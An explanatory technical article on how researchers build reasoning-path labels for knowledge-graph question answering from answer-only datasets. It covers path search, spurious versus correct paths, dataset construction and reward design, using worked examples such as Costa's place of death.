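# Constructing ground-truth reasoning traces when a dataset has only final answers

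## What a reasoning trace is and what would make one ground truth

A reasoning trace is the recorded sequence of steps that leads from a question to its answer. Most question-answering datasets used to train and test language models pair each question with a correct answer but include no trace. Researchers who want to train a model on reasoning steps, or reward it for them, have to build the traces themselves. They usually start from the known answer, look for sequences of steps that reach it, and try to discard those that reach it for the wrong reason. How much anyone can trust the resulting traces depends partly on what "ground truth" means for a trace, and researchers use the phrase in at least three different ways.

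### One question and its paths

The problem is easiest to see in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Figueira da Foz, country, Portugal). The subjects and objects are called entities. The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so the triples form a network with entities as nodes and relations as labelled arrows. Most of the work described here uses one of two large public graphs: Freebase, whose last version dates from 2015, and Wikidata, which volunteers still edit.

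Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, use this question as a worked example: in which country did Francisco José Fernandes Costa die? No single triple in their example graph holds the answer. One triple gives Figueira da Foz as the place of death, and another puts Figueira da Foz in Portugal. Answering takes two steps along the graph, or two hops:

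Costa → *place of death* → Figueira da Foz → *country* → Portugal

Costa is the topic entity, the entity named in the question from which the search starts. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of path. A relation path is only the sequence of relations (place of death, then country), which one can follow from any person in the graph. A reasoning path is one instance of that sequence with the entities filled in. A relation path often leads to several entities. In an example from *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026), "sibling, then nationality" starts from Elon Musk, passes through Kimbal Musk and ends at the USA, Canada and South Africa. Datasets therefore store a set of answers, though the set often has only one member.

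The same reasoning can also be written as a query in SPARQL, the standard language for searching such graphs. The query about Costa looks up his place of death, stores it in a variable, and returns that place's country. A query like this is an unusually good trace because it specifies every relation used and anyone can run it to check whether it returns the expected answer.

The example graph around Costa has fourteen triples and contains three more routes from Costa to Portugal within two hops. He was a citizen of Portugal, which takes one hop. He also held the post of Minister of Foreign Affairs, which two separate relations, "country" and "applies to jurisdiction", link to Portugal. All four routes are candidate paths because they consist of true facts and end at the right answer. Only one concerns where he died, so the other three are spurious paths. Someone who had only the question's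 entity, the graph and the answer "Portugal" could not tell which three were spurious.

### Why datasets hold answers and not steps

WebQuestions, an early and influential dataset, shows how the habit of recording only answers began. According to *A Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2020), its questions came from Google's search suggestions and its answers from paid crowd workers, with no record of the reasoning. A crowd worker can look up an answer on a web page, but writing a formal query requires knowledge of the graph.

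*The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) recounts why the field had come to doubt that annotated queries were worth collecting. Researchers believed the work was slow even for experts, some earlier results suggested that systems trained on answers alone did better, and success was usually measured by the final answer anyway. Later papers still cite cost. *A Survey on Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2021) lists the expense of labelling ground-truth paths among the obstacles for complex questions. Outside knowledge graphs, *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that curated long reasoning traces are costly to collect.

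### What researchers do with a trace

The most direct use of a trace is to train a model to imitate it. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer shows the model a question and its trace, and adjusts the model to make each token of the trace more probable. Luo and colleagues train a model this way to produce relation paths, but the trace can also be a long passage of text.

Traces can also serve as training data for a retriever, a component that selects a few relevant triples or paths from a very large graph to pass to a language model. Training it requires labels showing which triples matter for each question, and without traces those labels don't exist.

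The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts and the developer scores them. *Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores that recur throughout this subject. The outcome reward scores only the final answer, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of predicted answers that are correct) and recall (the fraction of correct answers that the model found). A model that answers "Portugal and Spain" to Costa's question has precision 1/2 and recall 1, so its outcome reward is 2/3. The path reward is the fraction of triples in a constructed trace whose subject, relation and object all appear as strings in the model's written reasoning. Reasoning that includes the place-of-death triple but not the second triple would score 1/2. The total reward is the outcome reward plus a fixed weight times the path reward.

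Yan and colleagues turn these scores into training with GRPO, group relative policy optimization. For each question the model samples a group of outputs, and each output receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training then makes outputs with positive advantage more likely and outputs with negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far one update can change the model. Suppose the four outputs in a group each take a different path from Costa to Portugal. All four answer correctly and earn an outcome reward of 1, so none has an advantage over the others, and the group does not affect which path the model learns to choose. If we add a path reward based on the right trace, the output about the place of death gets a higher advantage than the other three.

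The situation is realistic. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) asked several language models, now old, to write out their steps and checked them against Freebase, a knowledge graph. On one dataset, ChatGPT scored 49.9 for its answers and 37.1 for its reasoning, so some of its correct answers did not rest on a path the graph supports.

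### The trace as an unobserved variable

A little probability makes the difficulty exact. Write q for the question, a for the answer and z for the trace. The dataset records q and a, and z stays hidden. The probability that a model gives the answer is a sum over every trace it might have followed:

p(a | q) = Σ_z p(a | q, z) · p(z | q)

Luo and colleagues write this for knowledge graphs, where z is a relation path, and also condition on the graph. Zhou and colleagues write it for free text, where z is a passage of reasoning. If the number of hops in a graph is limited, there are finitely many traces, and a computer can often enumerate them. In free text z can be any string, and Zhou and colleagues call the sum intractable.

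What a builder of traces wants is the reverse quantity, the probability of a trace given both question and answer. Bayes' rule gives it:

p(z | q, a) = p(a | q, z) · p(z | q) / p(a | q)

When two traces both lead to the answer with certainty, such as Costa's place of death and Costa's citizenship, p(a | q, z) equals 1 for both, so the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their values of p(z | q). The answer therefore eliminates traces that don't lead to it but doesn't help choose among those that do. That choice has to depend on the wording of the question, through p(z | q), for which the dataset has no labels.

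Training on answers has the same limitation. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) derives the update that makes a correct answer more likely, which raises the probability of each trace in proportion to that trace's posterior. A trace that the model already favours and that happens to reach the right answer therefore gains probability, whether or not its steps make sense. Zhou and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, including GRPO, fits the same framework but gives more weight to questions the model already answers well.

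The simplest substitute for the unknown posterior is a uniform distribution over all paths that reach the answer. Luo and colleagues assume this distribution, then restrict the training labels to the shortest paths. In Costa's graph, the uniform rule would give each of the four paths a quarter of the weight. The shortest-path rule would keep the citizenship path and discard the correct one.

Gao and colleagues tested how well the final answer alone identifies the annotated path. They took 200 training questions from each of two datasets, all with more than one path that reaches an answer, and ranked each question's paths by how closely the entities they return match the full answer set. This is stricter than checking whether a path reaches one answer, because it penalizes paths that also return wrong entities. The path from the annotated query ranked first for 71.3% of the questions in WebQuestionsSP,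 whose questions are mostly simple, and for 22.2% in ComplexWebQuestions.

### Ground truth that an expert wrote

That measurement needed annotated queries for comparison, and WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) is the standard source of them. To build it, Yih and colleagues had five annotators who knew how Freebase is organised go through the 5,810 questions in WebQuestions. For each question, an annotator picked the topic entity, then the relation that leads from it to the answer, then any extra conditions, and the software assembled a SPARQL query from these choices. This produced complete queries for 4,737 questions. The annotators could not give one for the remaining 1,073, because the question was unclear ("where did romans go?") or Freebase was not a suitable source for the answer.

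Yih and colleagues then tested whether training on the annotated queries improved accuracy. They took the most accurate published system of the time, which assembles candidate queries piece by piece and ranks them, and trained it in two ways on the same 3,098 questions. To train with answers only, they collected candidate queries that connect the question's entities to the known answers and scored each by how well its results matched those answers. This method already searches backwards from the answer, without checking whether a query matches the question's meaning. To train with annotated queries, they gave a score of zero to any candidate inconsistent with the annotation and left the rest of the procedure almost unchanged. Using the annotated queries raised the average F1 on 1,639 test questions from 66.8 to 71.7, and the share of questions with an exactly correct answer set from 58.8%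 to 63.9%.

The system trained on answers often found the right relation but could settle on a related wrong one. For a question about the songs Justin Bieber wrote, for instance, it could choose the relation for an artist's tracks instead of the one for a composer's works. Yih and colleagues suspected that the gain from annotation came from reducing the number of paths between entities and answers, and they expected annotation to matter less in graphs with few such paths. That explanation is still useful, but their system predates today's language models, so the five-point gain doesn't show how much annotated traces would add now.

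They also timed one expert, who needed 21 seconds per question to label a query and 82 seconds to find all the answers by browsing, with similar accuracy (94% and 92%). This counts against the view that steps take too much effort to record, though the evidence comes from one person, fifty mostly simple questions and an interface that ranked the likely choices.

### Ground truth by construction

When dataset builders write a question from an existing query, they already know which path the question means. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, built ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) this way. They automatically extended queries from WebQSP, so that a query for films with Robert Pattinson became one for films with Robert Pattinson that Erwin Stoff produced. Templates turned the longer query into a clumsy English question, and crowd workers rewrote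 it as a natural one. All 34,689 examples come with their SPARQL query.

Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D*, went further with GrailQA and generated the formal queries from scratch. Graduate students threw out the queries that no real person would ask and wrote a plain question for each of the rest, which crowd workers then paraphrased. The dataset has 64,331 questions. When Gu and colleagues checked 100 of the students' questions by hand, three had a different meaning from their queries, mostly because the writer had read a relation in the wrong direction.

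Cattaneo and colleagues hand nearly all of this to language models. Their procedure, SynthKGQA, runs in four steps:

1. It samples a connected piece of the graph, typically 20 to 100 triples, by growing outwards from a random entity. The sampling favours entities with few connections, so that the piece reaches far enough for questions of several hops.
2. A language model receives the piece and the number of triples to use. It writes a question, and lists the triples needed, the answer, the entities named in the question and a SPARQL query.
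3. A program runs the query on the full graph. It discards the example if the model's answer is not among the results, or if any listed triple or named entity plays no part in the query.
4. Another language model rephrases the question in more natural English, and a program records the shape of the reasoning and whether all the named entities are really needed.

Between 10% and 25% of the candidates remain. The process produced GTSQA, using GPT-4.1 as the writer and Wikidata as the graph. The dataset has 32,099 questions with up to five hops, 30,477 for training and 1,622 for testing.

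Step 3 establishes that query, triples and answer agree with one another, but not that the English question means the same as the query, which is where GrailQA's three errors occurred. For the test questions, Cattaneo and colleagues required GPT-4o-mini to answer correctly twice when given the listed triples, and only 8 of 1,630 candidates failed. This suggests that the triples are sufficient, but it is weaker evidence that they are exactly what the question calls for. The better evidence is a human audit of 150 test questions, each read by two of three outside annotators. Both annotators judged that question and query matched or mostly matched for 92% of the questions, and there was no question where both saw a mismatch.

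Both checks covered only the test questions. The training questions, which a developer would learn from, went through only the four steps. About a quarter of them also name an entity that isn't needed to find the answer. One example is the question of which instrument both Yehonatan Geffen's child and the musician Francis Lickerish play. Wikidata lists guitar as Lickerish's only instrument, so the half of the trace that runs through Geffen's child is faithful to the question but unnecessary for the answer.

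### Ground truth inferred afterwards

Researchers build the remaining kind of trace when they have only an answer. Luo and colleagues' shortest paths are one example. Another is the output of Yan and colleagues' search-and-verify procedure, which collects every path from the topic entity to the answer within a hop limit and keeps those that a language model judges to match the question. Yan and colleagues call the remaining paths ground truth, as do others who use such labels. Here the term means a best guess, although it is also used for the work of WebQSP's annotators.

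These guesses can be checked more often than the literature suggests. WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA all include formal queries, and it is not hard to extract a path from one. Cattaneo and colleagues describe CWQ as lacking ground-truth subgraphs, but this is true only in the sense that the dataset does not supply them ready-made. Nguyen and colleagues change the query's command from SELECT, which returns answers, to CONSTRUCT, which returns the triples that produced them. They then search that small graph for paths from a topic entity to an answer. This gave them reference paths for 1,421 test questions in CWQ and 1,813 in GrailQA, counting only questions of two or more hops. Gao and colleagues likewise extract paths from the queries in WebQSP and CWQ, and use them to grade labels that other methods had inferred from answers.

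A reference path contains less information than the query behind it. WebQSP's annotation for "who voiced meg on family guy?" runs from the character Meg Griffin through a television appearance to an actor, and it requires that the series be Family Guy and the performance be a voice role. The path from Meg to the actor omits both conditions. A path also cannot express superlatives, comparisons or counts, and about 17% of GrailQA's questions involve one of them.

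The reference trace is also not always the only acceptable route to the answer. One GTSQA question asks which country is home to the administrative region that includes Nieuw-Weerdinge, a village in the Netherlands. The reference path goes through the municipality of Emmen, but Wikidata also links the village directly to the country, and Cattaneo and colleagues accept that the direct link answers the question equally well. Anyone who grades inferred traces by exact agreement with a reference will mark some sound traces as wrong.

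## Searching for every path to the known answer

When a dataset records only a question and its answer, the usual first step towards a trace is to list every path in the graph that joins the two. Yan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both do this with breadth-first search, which explores all the one-hop paths, then all the two-hop paths, and so on. The procedure needs a topic entity, the known answers and a hop limit L:

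1. Start a list with one path of length zero, the topic entity alone.
2. Extend every path on the list by every triple that touches its last entity. Skip an extension that returns to an entity already on the path.
3. Whenever a new path ends in a known answer, save it as a candidate path.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the paths are L hops long.
5. If the question names several entities, run the search from each.

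With a limit of two hops, the search from Costa finds the four candidate paths described earlier. It finds the citizenship path at the first hop and the other three at the second.

Standard breadth-first search visits each entity only once, so the size of the graph limits the computation it needs. But here it would reach Portugal through citizenship and then ignore the later path through Figueira da Foz, which is the one we need. A search for traces has to keep separate paths to the same entity, which takes a lot of computation.

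### What the search costs

If every entity has b links, about b^L paths of L hops start from each entity. The part of Freebase that Gao and colleagues use has 2,566,291 entities and 8,309,105 triples. Each triple links two entities, so the average entity has about 6.5 links. But questions tend to be about well-known people and places, which have many more. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a question's entity often has hundreds or even thousands of triples that could start a path.

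Because the answer is known, a program can avoid most of this work by searching from both ends. It searches forward from the topic entity for half the hops and backward from the answer for the rest, then joins the paths that end at the same entity. For an even L, the two searches explore about 2b^(L/2) paths in total, instead of about b^L.

| Hop limit | One-way search, b = 6.5 | One-way search, b = 100 | Search from both ends, b = 100 |
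|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 275 | 1,000,000 | 10,100 |
| 4 | 1,785 | 100,000,000 | 20,000 |

Searching from both ends saves less work when the answer is a hub such as a large country, because the backward search has to start with every triple that points to it, and there may be millions. It also doesn't reduce the number of paths that connect the question to the answer. If links fell at random among 2.57 million entities, about 39 of 100 million four-hop paths would reach any given answer by chance, and many more would reach a popular one. A person or program must later judge each of these candidate paths.

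Some candidates are also duplicates that express the same facts through different relations. Cattaneo and colleagues note that Wikidata has pairs of inverse relations, such as "child" and "father". A search that follows triples in both directions can go from parent to child through either relation, so a chain across two generations can appear in up to four versions.

In practice, hop limits are low. Gao and colleagues stop at two hops for WebQSP and three for CWQ, although they say CWQ's questions need up to four. When Cattaneo and colleagues tested Graph-Constrained Reasoning, a system that indexes the paths around a question's entities before answering, they kept it to two hops because longer paths were computationally impractical.

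### Which paths to collect

The cheapest option is to collect only the shortest paths, as Luo and colleagues do. In Costa's graph this discards the correct path, and longer questions fare worse. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" The right path takes three hops:

Gregory → *child* → St. Vrtanes I → *child* → St. Husik I → *canonization status* → saint

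Gregory is a saint too, so a single triple joins him to the answer, and a shortest-path search stops there. They call such a path a shortcut. They measured how much shortest paths overlap with the right triples in their GTSQA dataset, where those triples are known. For four-hop questions, only 13% of the triples on shortest paths belonged to the reference trace, and more than 72% of the triples in the reference trace were not on any shortest path.

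The most direct remedy is to take all paths within a fixed hop limit. Yan and colleagues do this to miss as few paths as possible, though they do not report the limit. Yao and colleagues adjust the limit to the question. They find the shortest distance d_min between the question's entity and the answer, then collect paths of length d_min to d_min + 2. Gregory's path just fits, since d_min is 1 and the path has three hops. A question about his great-grandchild would need four hops, but the shortcut would still have one, so the right path would be too long to be collected.

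The ReG system in *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds its pool from the shortest paths plus the one-hop neighbourhoods of the question's entities and the answers. The neighbourhoods supply relevant facts that are not on the path. In one example, the question is which rocket engines use liquid oxygen and have a chamber pressure below 79.0. The shortest path from liquid oxygen to the Rocketdyne F-1 engine confirms the oxidizer, but the engine's chamber pressure is a separate fact, one hop beyond the end of the path.

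| Candidate set | Costa's place of death (2 hops) | Gregory's grandchild (3 hops) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths only | Missed | Missed |
| All paths up to L hops (Yan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues) | Found if L ≥ 2 | Found if L ≥ 3 |
| d_min to d_min + 2 hops (Yao and colleagues) | Found | Found |
| Shortest paths plus neighbourhoods (Zou and colleagues) | At best as two separate one-hop pieces | Middle step missing |

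Zou and colleagues start from shortest paths, arguing that these include most of the evidence. This claim is plausible for WebQSP, where no question needs more than two hops. The GTSQA figures suggest that it fails for longer chains, and one-hop neighbourhoods can restore only the first and last steps of a chain. GTSQA uses Wikidata and questions written by a language model, so the exact percentages may not hold for Freebase.

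Even in this restricted pool, Zou and colleagues counted an average of 275.16 candidates per question on GrailQA and a maximum of 98,602. They shrink the pool in two ways before giving it to a language model. If a question has several correct answers, they keep one, assuming that correct answers usually share the same reasoning. They then merge all paths with the same sequence of relations, so that a hundred paths through a hundred different people become one candidate. This reduces the average to 13.54 and the maximum to 137, few enough to fit in one prompt.

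Merging paths by relation sequence does little harm when a trace is just a relation path, because the sequence is kept. Keeping only one answer is riskier, because a path can reach that answer but none of the others, and this can't be detected from the pool once the others are discarded.

### A lower bound on finding the exact evidence

One could imagine skipping the path search altogether. A program would show a language model one set of triples after another and use the model's verdicts to work towards the right set. Zou and colleagues argue that this is intractable and offer a proof. In their setup the graph has N triples, of which an unknown subset G* is exactly the evidence that the question needs. In each round the program proposes a subset S, and an idealised model returns a score:

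r(S) = (s · |S ∩ G*| − δ · |S \ G*|) / (s · |G*|)

Here s is the credit for each relevant triple and δ is the penalty for each irrelevant one. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when S = G*. They prove that any program that proposes G* at some point with probability at least 1 − ε needs a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as (1 − ε)N / log N, or as (1 − ε)N if all its proposals have the same constant size.

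The proof counts bits. A graph of N triples has 2^N subsets, so identifying one takes N bits. The score depends only on how many relevant and irrelevant triples S contains, so it can take roughly N different values, and each reply carries at most about log N bits. Identifying the subset therefore takes at least on the order of N / log N queries. For 8.3 million triples, that is about 360,000 queries for a single question, ignoring constant factors.

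The general bound of N / log N does not hold for small evidence sets. The proof uses 2^N because it treats every subset of the graph as equally likely, including those with millions of triples, but Zou and colleagues assume elsewhere that the evidence is a small set whose size does not grow with the graph. If the evidence has four triples, identifying them among 8.3 million takes only about 87 bits, and the same argument gives a minimum of about four queries. After a few test queries to fix the constants, the program can propose half the graph, calculate from the score how many of the four triples are in it, and keep halving. It would find all four in about 92 queries.

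Their practical conclusion still holds, but for a simpler reason. No language model can read half of Freebase in one prompt. If a prompt holds 1,000 triples and none is relevant, the reply rules out only those 1,000, so covering the graph would take about 8,300 prompts per question. Path search avoids this by looking near the topic entity and the answer, where the evidence usually lies. The theorem doesn't take that closeness into account.

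### What the search misses

One step in English can take two hops in the graph, so a hop limit excludes more than it seems to. Freebase often represents a fact with several parts as an unnamed node. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a node labelled only "m.048prwp" stands between Japan and Sudan, so "imports from" takes two hops.

In the same case, the question asks for the country with ISO number 736 that imports from Japan, but the graph given to the model has no triple for the ISO number. A search can find the trade path to Sudan, but that path doesn't distinguish Sudan from Japan's other customers. Raising the hop limit wouldn't help, because the fact that would distinguish it is missing from the graph. When no path reaches an answer, Gao and colleagues drop that pairing of question and entity from training. This works for empty results, but not for results that contain only wrong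 paths. With a two-hop limit, for example, the search for Gregory's grandchild still returns the shortcut.

The search also depends on starting from the right entity. Yan and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both assume that the question's entities are already correctly matched to entities in the graph, and Cattaneo and colleagues supply the matches with their dataset. Without these matches, a program has to make them from the text. If it matched Costa to another Portuguese politician of the same name, the search would return several paths to Portugal made up of true facts about the wrong man.

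The hardest omissions concern questions whose evidence is not a single path. Yan and colleagues give this one: "What states does the Colorado River run through in the Mountain Time Zone?" The recorded answers are Colorado, Nevada and Arizona. For Arizona, the search returns two one-hop paths:

Colorado River → *partially contained by* → Arizona

Mountain Time Zone → *time zone of* → Arizona

(The graph stores the second triple in the other direction.) Neither path answers the question alone. The river path also leads to Utah, which is not among the recorded answers, and the time-zone path would also lead to a state that the river never touches. Only the two paths together justify Arizona, so a program that judges or rewards paths one at a time has no single correct path to choose. Utah does keep Mountain Time, so its absence from the answers seems to come from another missing triple, which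 has affected the answer key as well as the evidence.

Such questions are common in datasets designed to be difficult. About 70% of GTSQA's test questions name two or more entities, all of which are necessary. Cattaneo and colleagues found that systems that follow paths from each entity more or less independently often retrieved the answer but missed much of the evidence for it.

A question can also depend on an extra fact about an entity in the middle of a path. In a worked example from Zou and colleagues' prompt, the question is which manufacturer produced the Little Joe rocket and also worked with Boeing on a rocket above a certain mass. The answer, North American Aviation, needs three pieces of evidence: a path from Little Joe, a path from Boeing through the Saturn V, and the Saturn V's mass. The prompt lists all three. But the pool that Zou and colleagues define, made up of shortest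 paths and one-hop neighbourhoods, would not contain the mass, because the Saturn V is named in neither the question nor the answer.

Superlative questions need evidence about entities other than the answer. To show that one country is the largest of Spain's neighbours, a trace must include the areas of the others, but a search that keeps only paths ending in the answer discards them. Counting questions are worse, because no path through the links ends at the answer. Zou and colleagues mention the question of how many distilled spirits are associated with tequila, where the answer is a number found by counting tequila's links.

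The alternative is to search over whole queries, which can count, compare and intersect, but the space is far larger. *Effective Search of Logical Forms for Weakly Supervised Knowledge-Based Question Answering* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a complex question takes seven or eight operations with up to 20 choices for each, which gives between 1.3 billion and 26 billion combinations. Grammar rules cut this to between 10,000 and 100,000, but the program still has to run each query on the graph to check whether it returns the answer. Searches therefore usually covered only part of the space. On CSQA, a large dataset of complex questions, a basic breadth-first search found a query that returned the right answer for about 43% of questions involving quantities and 25% of those involving comparisons.

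Shen and colleagues improved on this by using the question's wording to narrow the search. They ran the full search on a tenth of the training questions and trained a small model on the results to predict which operations a question calls for, such as a "less than" test. They then searched again using only the predicted operations. The share of all questions with at least one successful query rose from 71% to 80%, and the search ran about three times as fast. A query counted as successful merely for returning the right answer. These results predate language models that can draft a query directly from the question.

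These omissions carry through to the final labels, because a verifier that only accepts or rejects candidates, as a language model does in search-and-verify, can remove wrong paths but cannot add missing ones. For GTSQA's four-hop questions, collecting only shortest paths misses more than 72% of the correct triples, and even a perfect verifier of this kind could not recover them.

Collecting more paths raises that ceiling but makes it harder for the verifier to pick out the reference path. Gao and colleagues grouped questions by the number of paths that reach an answer and tested several ways of picking the reference path, including asking GPT-4o. Every method picked it less often as the number of paths grew.

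## Paths that reach the right answer for the wrong reason

A path is spurious for a question when every fact in it is true and it ends at a right answer, but it doesn't express what the question asks. The same path can be correct for another question. For example, Costa's citizenship is a spurious path to Portugal when the question is where he died, but the correct path when the question is which country he was a citizen of.

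A trace can also reach the right answer through a false fact. Suppose a model writes that Costa died in Lisbon and that Lisbon is in Portugal. The relations and the answer are right, but Costa died in Figueira da Foz, so this is a false path. A graph search returns a false path only if the graph contains an error, whereas a model that writes its own reasoning can produce one even when the graph is correct. Checking each fact against the graph exposes false paths but not spurious ones, because the facts in a spurious path are all true.

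An incomplete path drops one of the question's conditions. Chakraborty, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction to Neural Network based Approaches for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, illustrate this with "What books did Michael Crichton write before 1991?" In their example, Crichton wrote no books after 1991, so a query for all his novels returns the same list as a query with the date limit. They call a query spurious if it returns the right answer without capturing the question's full meaning, as the query without the date limit does.

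It helps to distinguish incomplete paths from spurious ones, because a single path often can't cover every condition in a question. The question about the Colorado River and the Mountain Time Zone needs two paths, each incomplete. If both counted as spurious, the question would have no correct path.

Researchers don't always apply this distinction consistently. For the question "What team with mascot named Champ did Tyson Chandler play for?", Yao and colleagues accept the path from Chandler to the Dallas Mavericks but reject the path from Champ to the Mavericks, although each covers half of the question. Chandler played for several teams, so the path they accept would also return wrong teams.

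Finally, a valid alternative answers the question as well as the reference path does, by another route.

| Kind of path | Are its facts true? | What it expresses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Yes | A different question | Costa's citizenship, for the country where he died |
| False | No | The question | Costa's death in Lisbon |
| Incomplete | Yes | Part of the question | Crichton's novels, without the date limit |
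| Valid alternative | Yes | The question, by another route | Nieuw-Weerdinge's direct link to the Netherlands |

### From spurious programs to spurious paths

The idea comes from semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a small program that runs on a database. Researchers began training parsers on answers alone because only experts could write the programs, and they soon found that wrong programs sometimes returned the right answer.

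Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, set out the terms clearly. A program is consistent if it returns the known answer, and consistent programs are either correct or spurious. They use a table of an athlete's results and the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", whose answer is Thailand:

| Venue | Event | Year | Time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
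| Hungary | 400m | 2001 | 47.12 | 2nd |
| Finland | 400m | 2003 | 46.69 | 1st |
| Germany | 400m | 2005 | 46.62 | 11th |
| Thailand | relay | 2007 | 182.05 | 1st |
| China | relay | 2008 | 180.32 | 7th |

A correct program selects the rows with a first-place finish and returns the venue of the last one. One spurious program returns the venue of the row with the longest time. Another subtracts one from the year in the bottom row to get 2007, then returns that year's venue. Both spurious programs return the correct answer, Thailand, without checking for first-place finishes.

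Pasupat and Liang also found that more general rules for combining operations let a search produce correct programs for more questions, but also many more spurious programs. Earlier systems restricted these rules to keep the search manageable, and one such system could produce a correct program for only 53.5% of questions. More general rules raised the figure to 76%. Raising the hop limit of a graph search similarly finds correct paths for more questions but lets in more spurious ones.

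The problem persisted through several generations of parsers. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, still considered it the main difficulty of learning from answers, and Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, described it as longstanding. Gao and colleagues now use the word "spurious" for paths in knowledge graphs. Their example is a question about Elon Musk's sibling. The paths "nationality" and "sibling, then nationality" both lead from Musk to the right answers, but only the longer path matches the question.

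### How many wrong paths survive by chance

If a search tries N candidates with wrong reasoning, and each has probability p of reaching the right answer by luck, the expected number that pass a check of the final answer is N·p. This holds even if the candidates are not independent, because expected values always add.

Yes/no questions are the worst case. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2018) uses a dataset in which a program must decide whether a sentence about a picture is true, so a random program is right about half the time. Gupta and colleagues show four candidate programs for the sentence "There is a yellow object above a black object". All four return "true", but only one has the same meaning as the sentence.

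Each sentence in the dataset comes with four pictures and a true-or-false label for each. Goldman and colleagues count a program as successful only if it is right on all four, which cuts the chance of a lucky match from 1/2 to 1/16.

When the answer is one of thousands of entities, luck matters much less, at least while the search is small. The table assumes one correct candidate in addition to the N wrong ones. Its last column also assumes that the wrong candidates succeed or fail independently.

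| Answer | p | Wrong candidates N | Expected spurious survivors N·p | Chance that a survivor picked at random is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, one picture | 1/2 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.2% |
| True or false, four pictures | 1/16 | 1,000 | 62.5 | 1.6% |
| One of 5,000 entities | 1/5,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 91% |
| One of 5,000 entities | 1/5,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.5% |

The last row matters for long questions. A three-hop search can easily reach a million paths, and a pool of 5,000 possible answers then gives little protection against wrong paths that happen to reach the right answer.

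A wrong path is less likely to pass as correct when a question has several answers, because it may hit one of ten answers by luck but will rarely return exactly those ten. However, Gao and colleagues report that 51.2% of WebQSP's questions and 70.6% of CWQ's have a single answer. This difference may partly explain why ranking paths by their overlap with the answer set found the annotated path much less often on CWQ than on WebQSP.

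### Why real graphs are worse than chance

The probability p that a wrong path ends at the right answer is rarely as low as one over the number of entities in the graph. A question that starts "in which country" has about 200 possible answers, however large the graph is. Of a thousand wrong paths that end at a country, about five would end at the right one even if they were spread evenly across countries.

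They are not spread evenly, because some entities have far more links than others. Let π_v be the probability that a wrong path ends at entity v. If answers follow the same distribution, which is plausible when people ask mostly about well-known things, the chance of a lucky match is

p = Σ_v π_v²

With 5,000 equally likely entities, p is 1/5,000. If ten hubs each attract 5% of all paths and the other 4,990 entities share the remaining half, p rises to about 1/40. A thousand wrong candidates would then leave 25 spurious paths on average, instead of 0.2.

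Hubs also do damage in the middle of a path. One question in Yao and colleagues' collection is "What country close to Russia has a religious organization named Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church?" Among its shortest paths is this one:

Russia → *took part in* → 2010 Winter Olympics → *participating country* → Ukraine

The same node links Russia to every other country at those Games, so it creates a spurious path for almost any question that names one of these countries and has another as its answer.

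Correlated relations are a bigger problem than hubs because their matches are not due to luck. People usually die in the country they are citizens of, and brothers usually share a nationality, so p is close to 1 for these pairs of relations. Neighbouring countries also share institutions. For a question about which country borders England, Yao and colleagues found paths to Wales through a court, a police federation and a utility company that operate in both.

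Correlation can also mislead the people who judge paths. Another of Yao and colleagues' questions is about a city where both Charlton Heston and a professional athlete were born, and the recorded answer is Los Angeles. The candidate paths go through a place where Heston lived, the place where he died and the birthplace of his son. Yao and colleagues accept the path through the place where he lived, because people often live where they were born. That correlation fails here, since Heston was born in Illinois. The recorded answer is wrong for the question as worded, so no path to Los Angeles could have been correct.

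### Gregory, Tupac and Nieuw-Weerdinge

The one-step shortcut in the question about Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild is clearly spurious, because it gives the canonization status of a different person. It still reaches the right answer, which isn't very surprising because canonization status has only a handful of common values.

Yao and colleagues' question about Tupac Shakur is less tidy than it looks: "What movie with film character named Mr. Woodson did Tupac star in?" The answer is *Gridlock'd*. One path follows his film roles, and another follows his music:

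Tupac → *film role* → (unnamed node) → *film* → Gridlock'd

Tupac → *featured on recording* → Out The Moon → *release* → Gridlock'd

The music path is spurious, since it would still be true if he had never appeared in the film. It may not even reach the answer. A recording's releases are normally albums, so the path probably ends at the soundtrack, which has the same name as the film. If so, it became a candidate only because a program matched entities by name instead of by identifier.

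Yao and colleagues accept the film path as the rational one, but it is incomplete by the definitions above. It omits Mr. Woodson, and the same relations lead from Tupac to every film he acted in. A second path, from the character to the film, would have to supply the missing condition.

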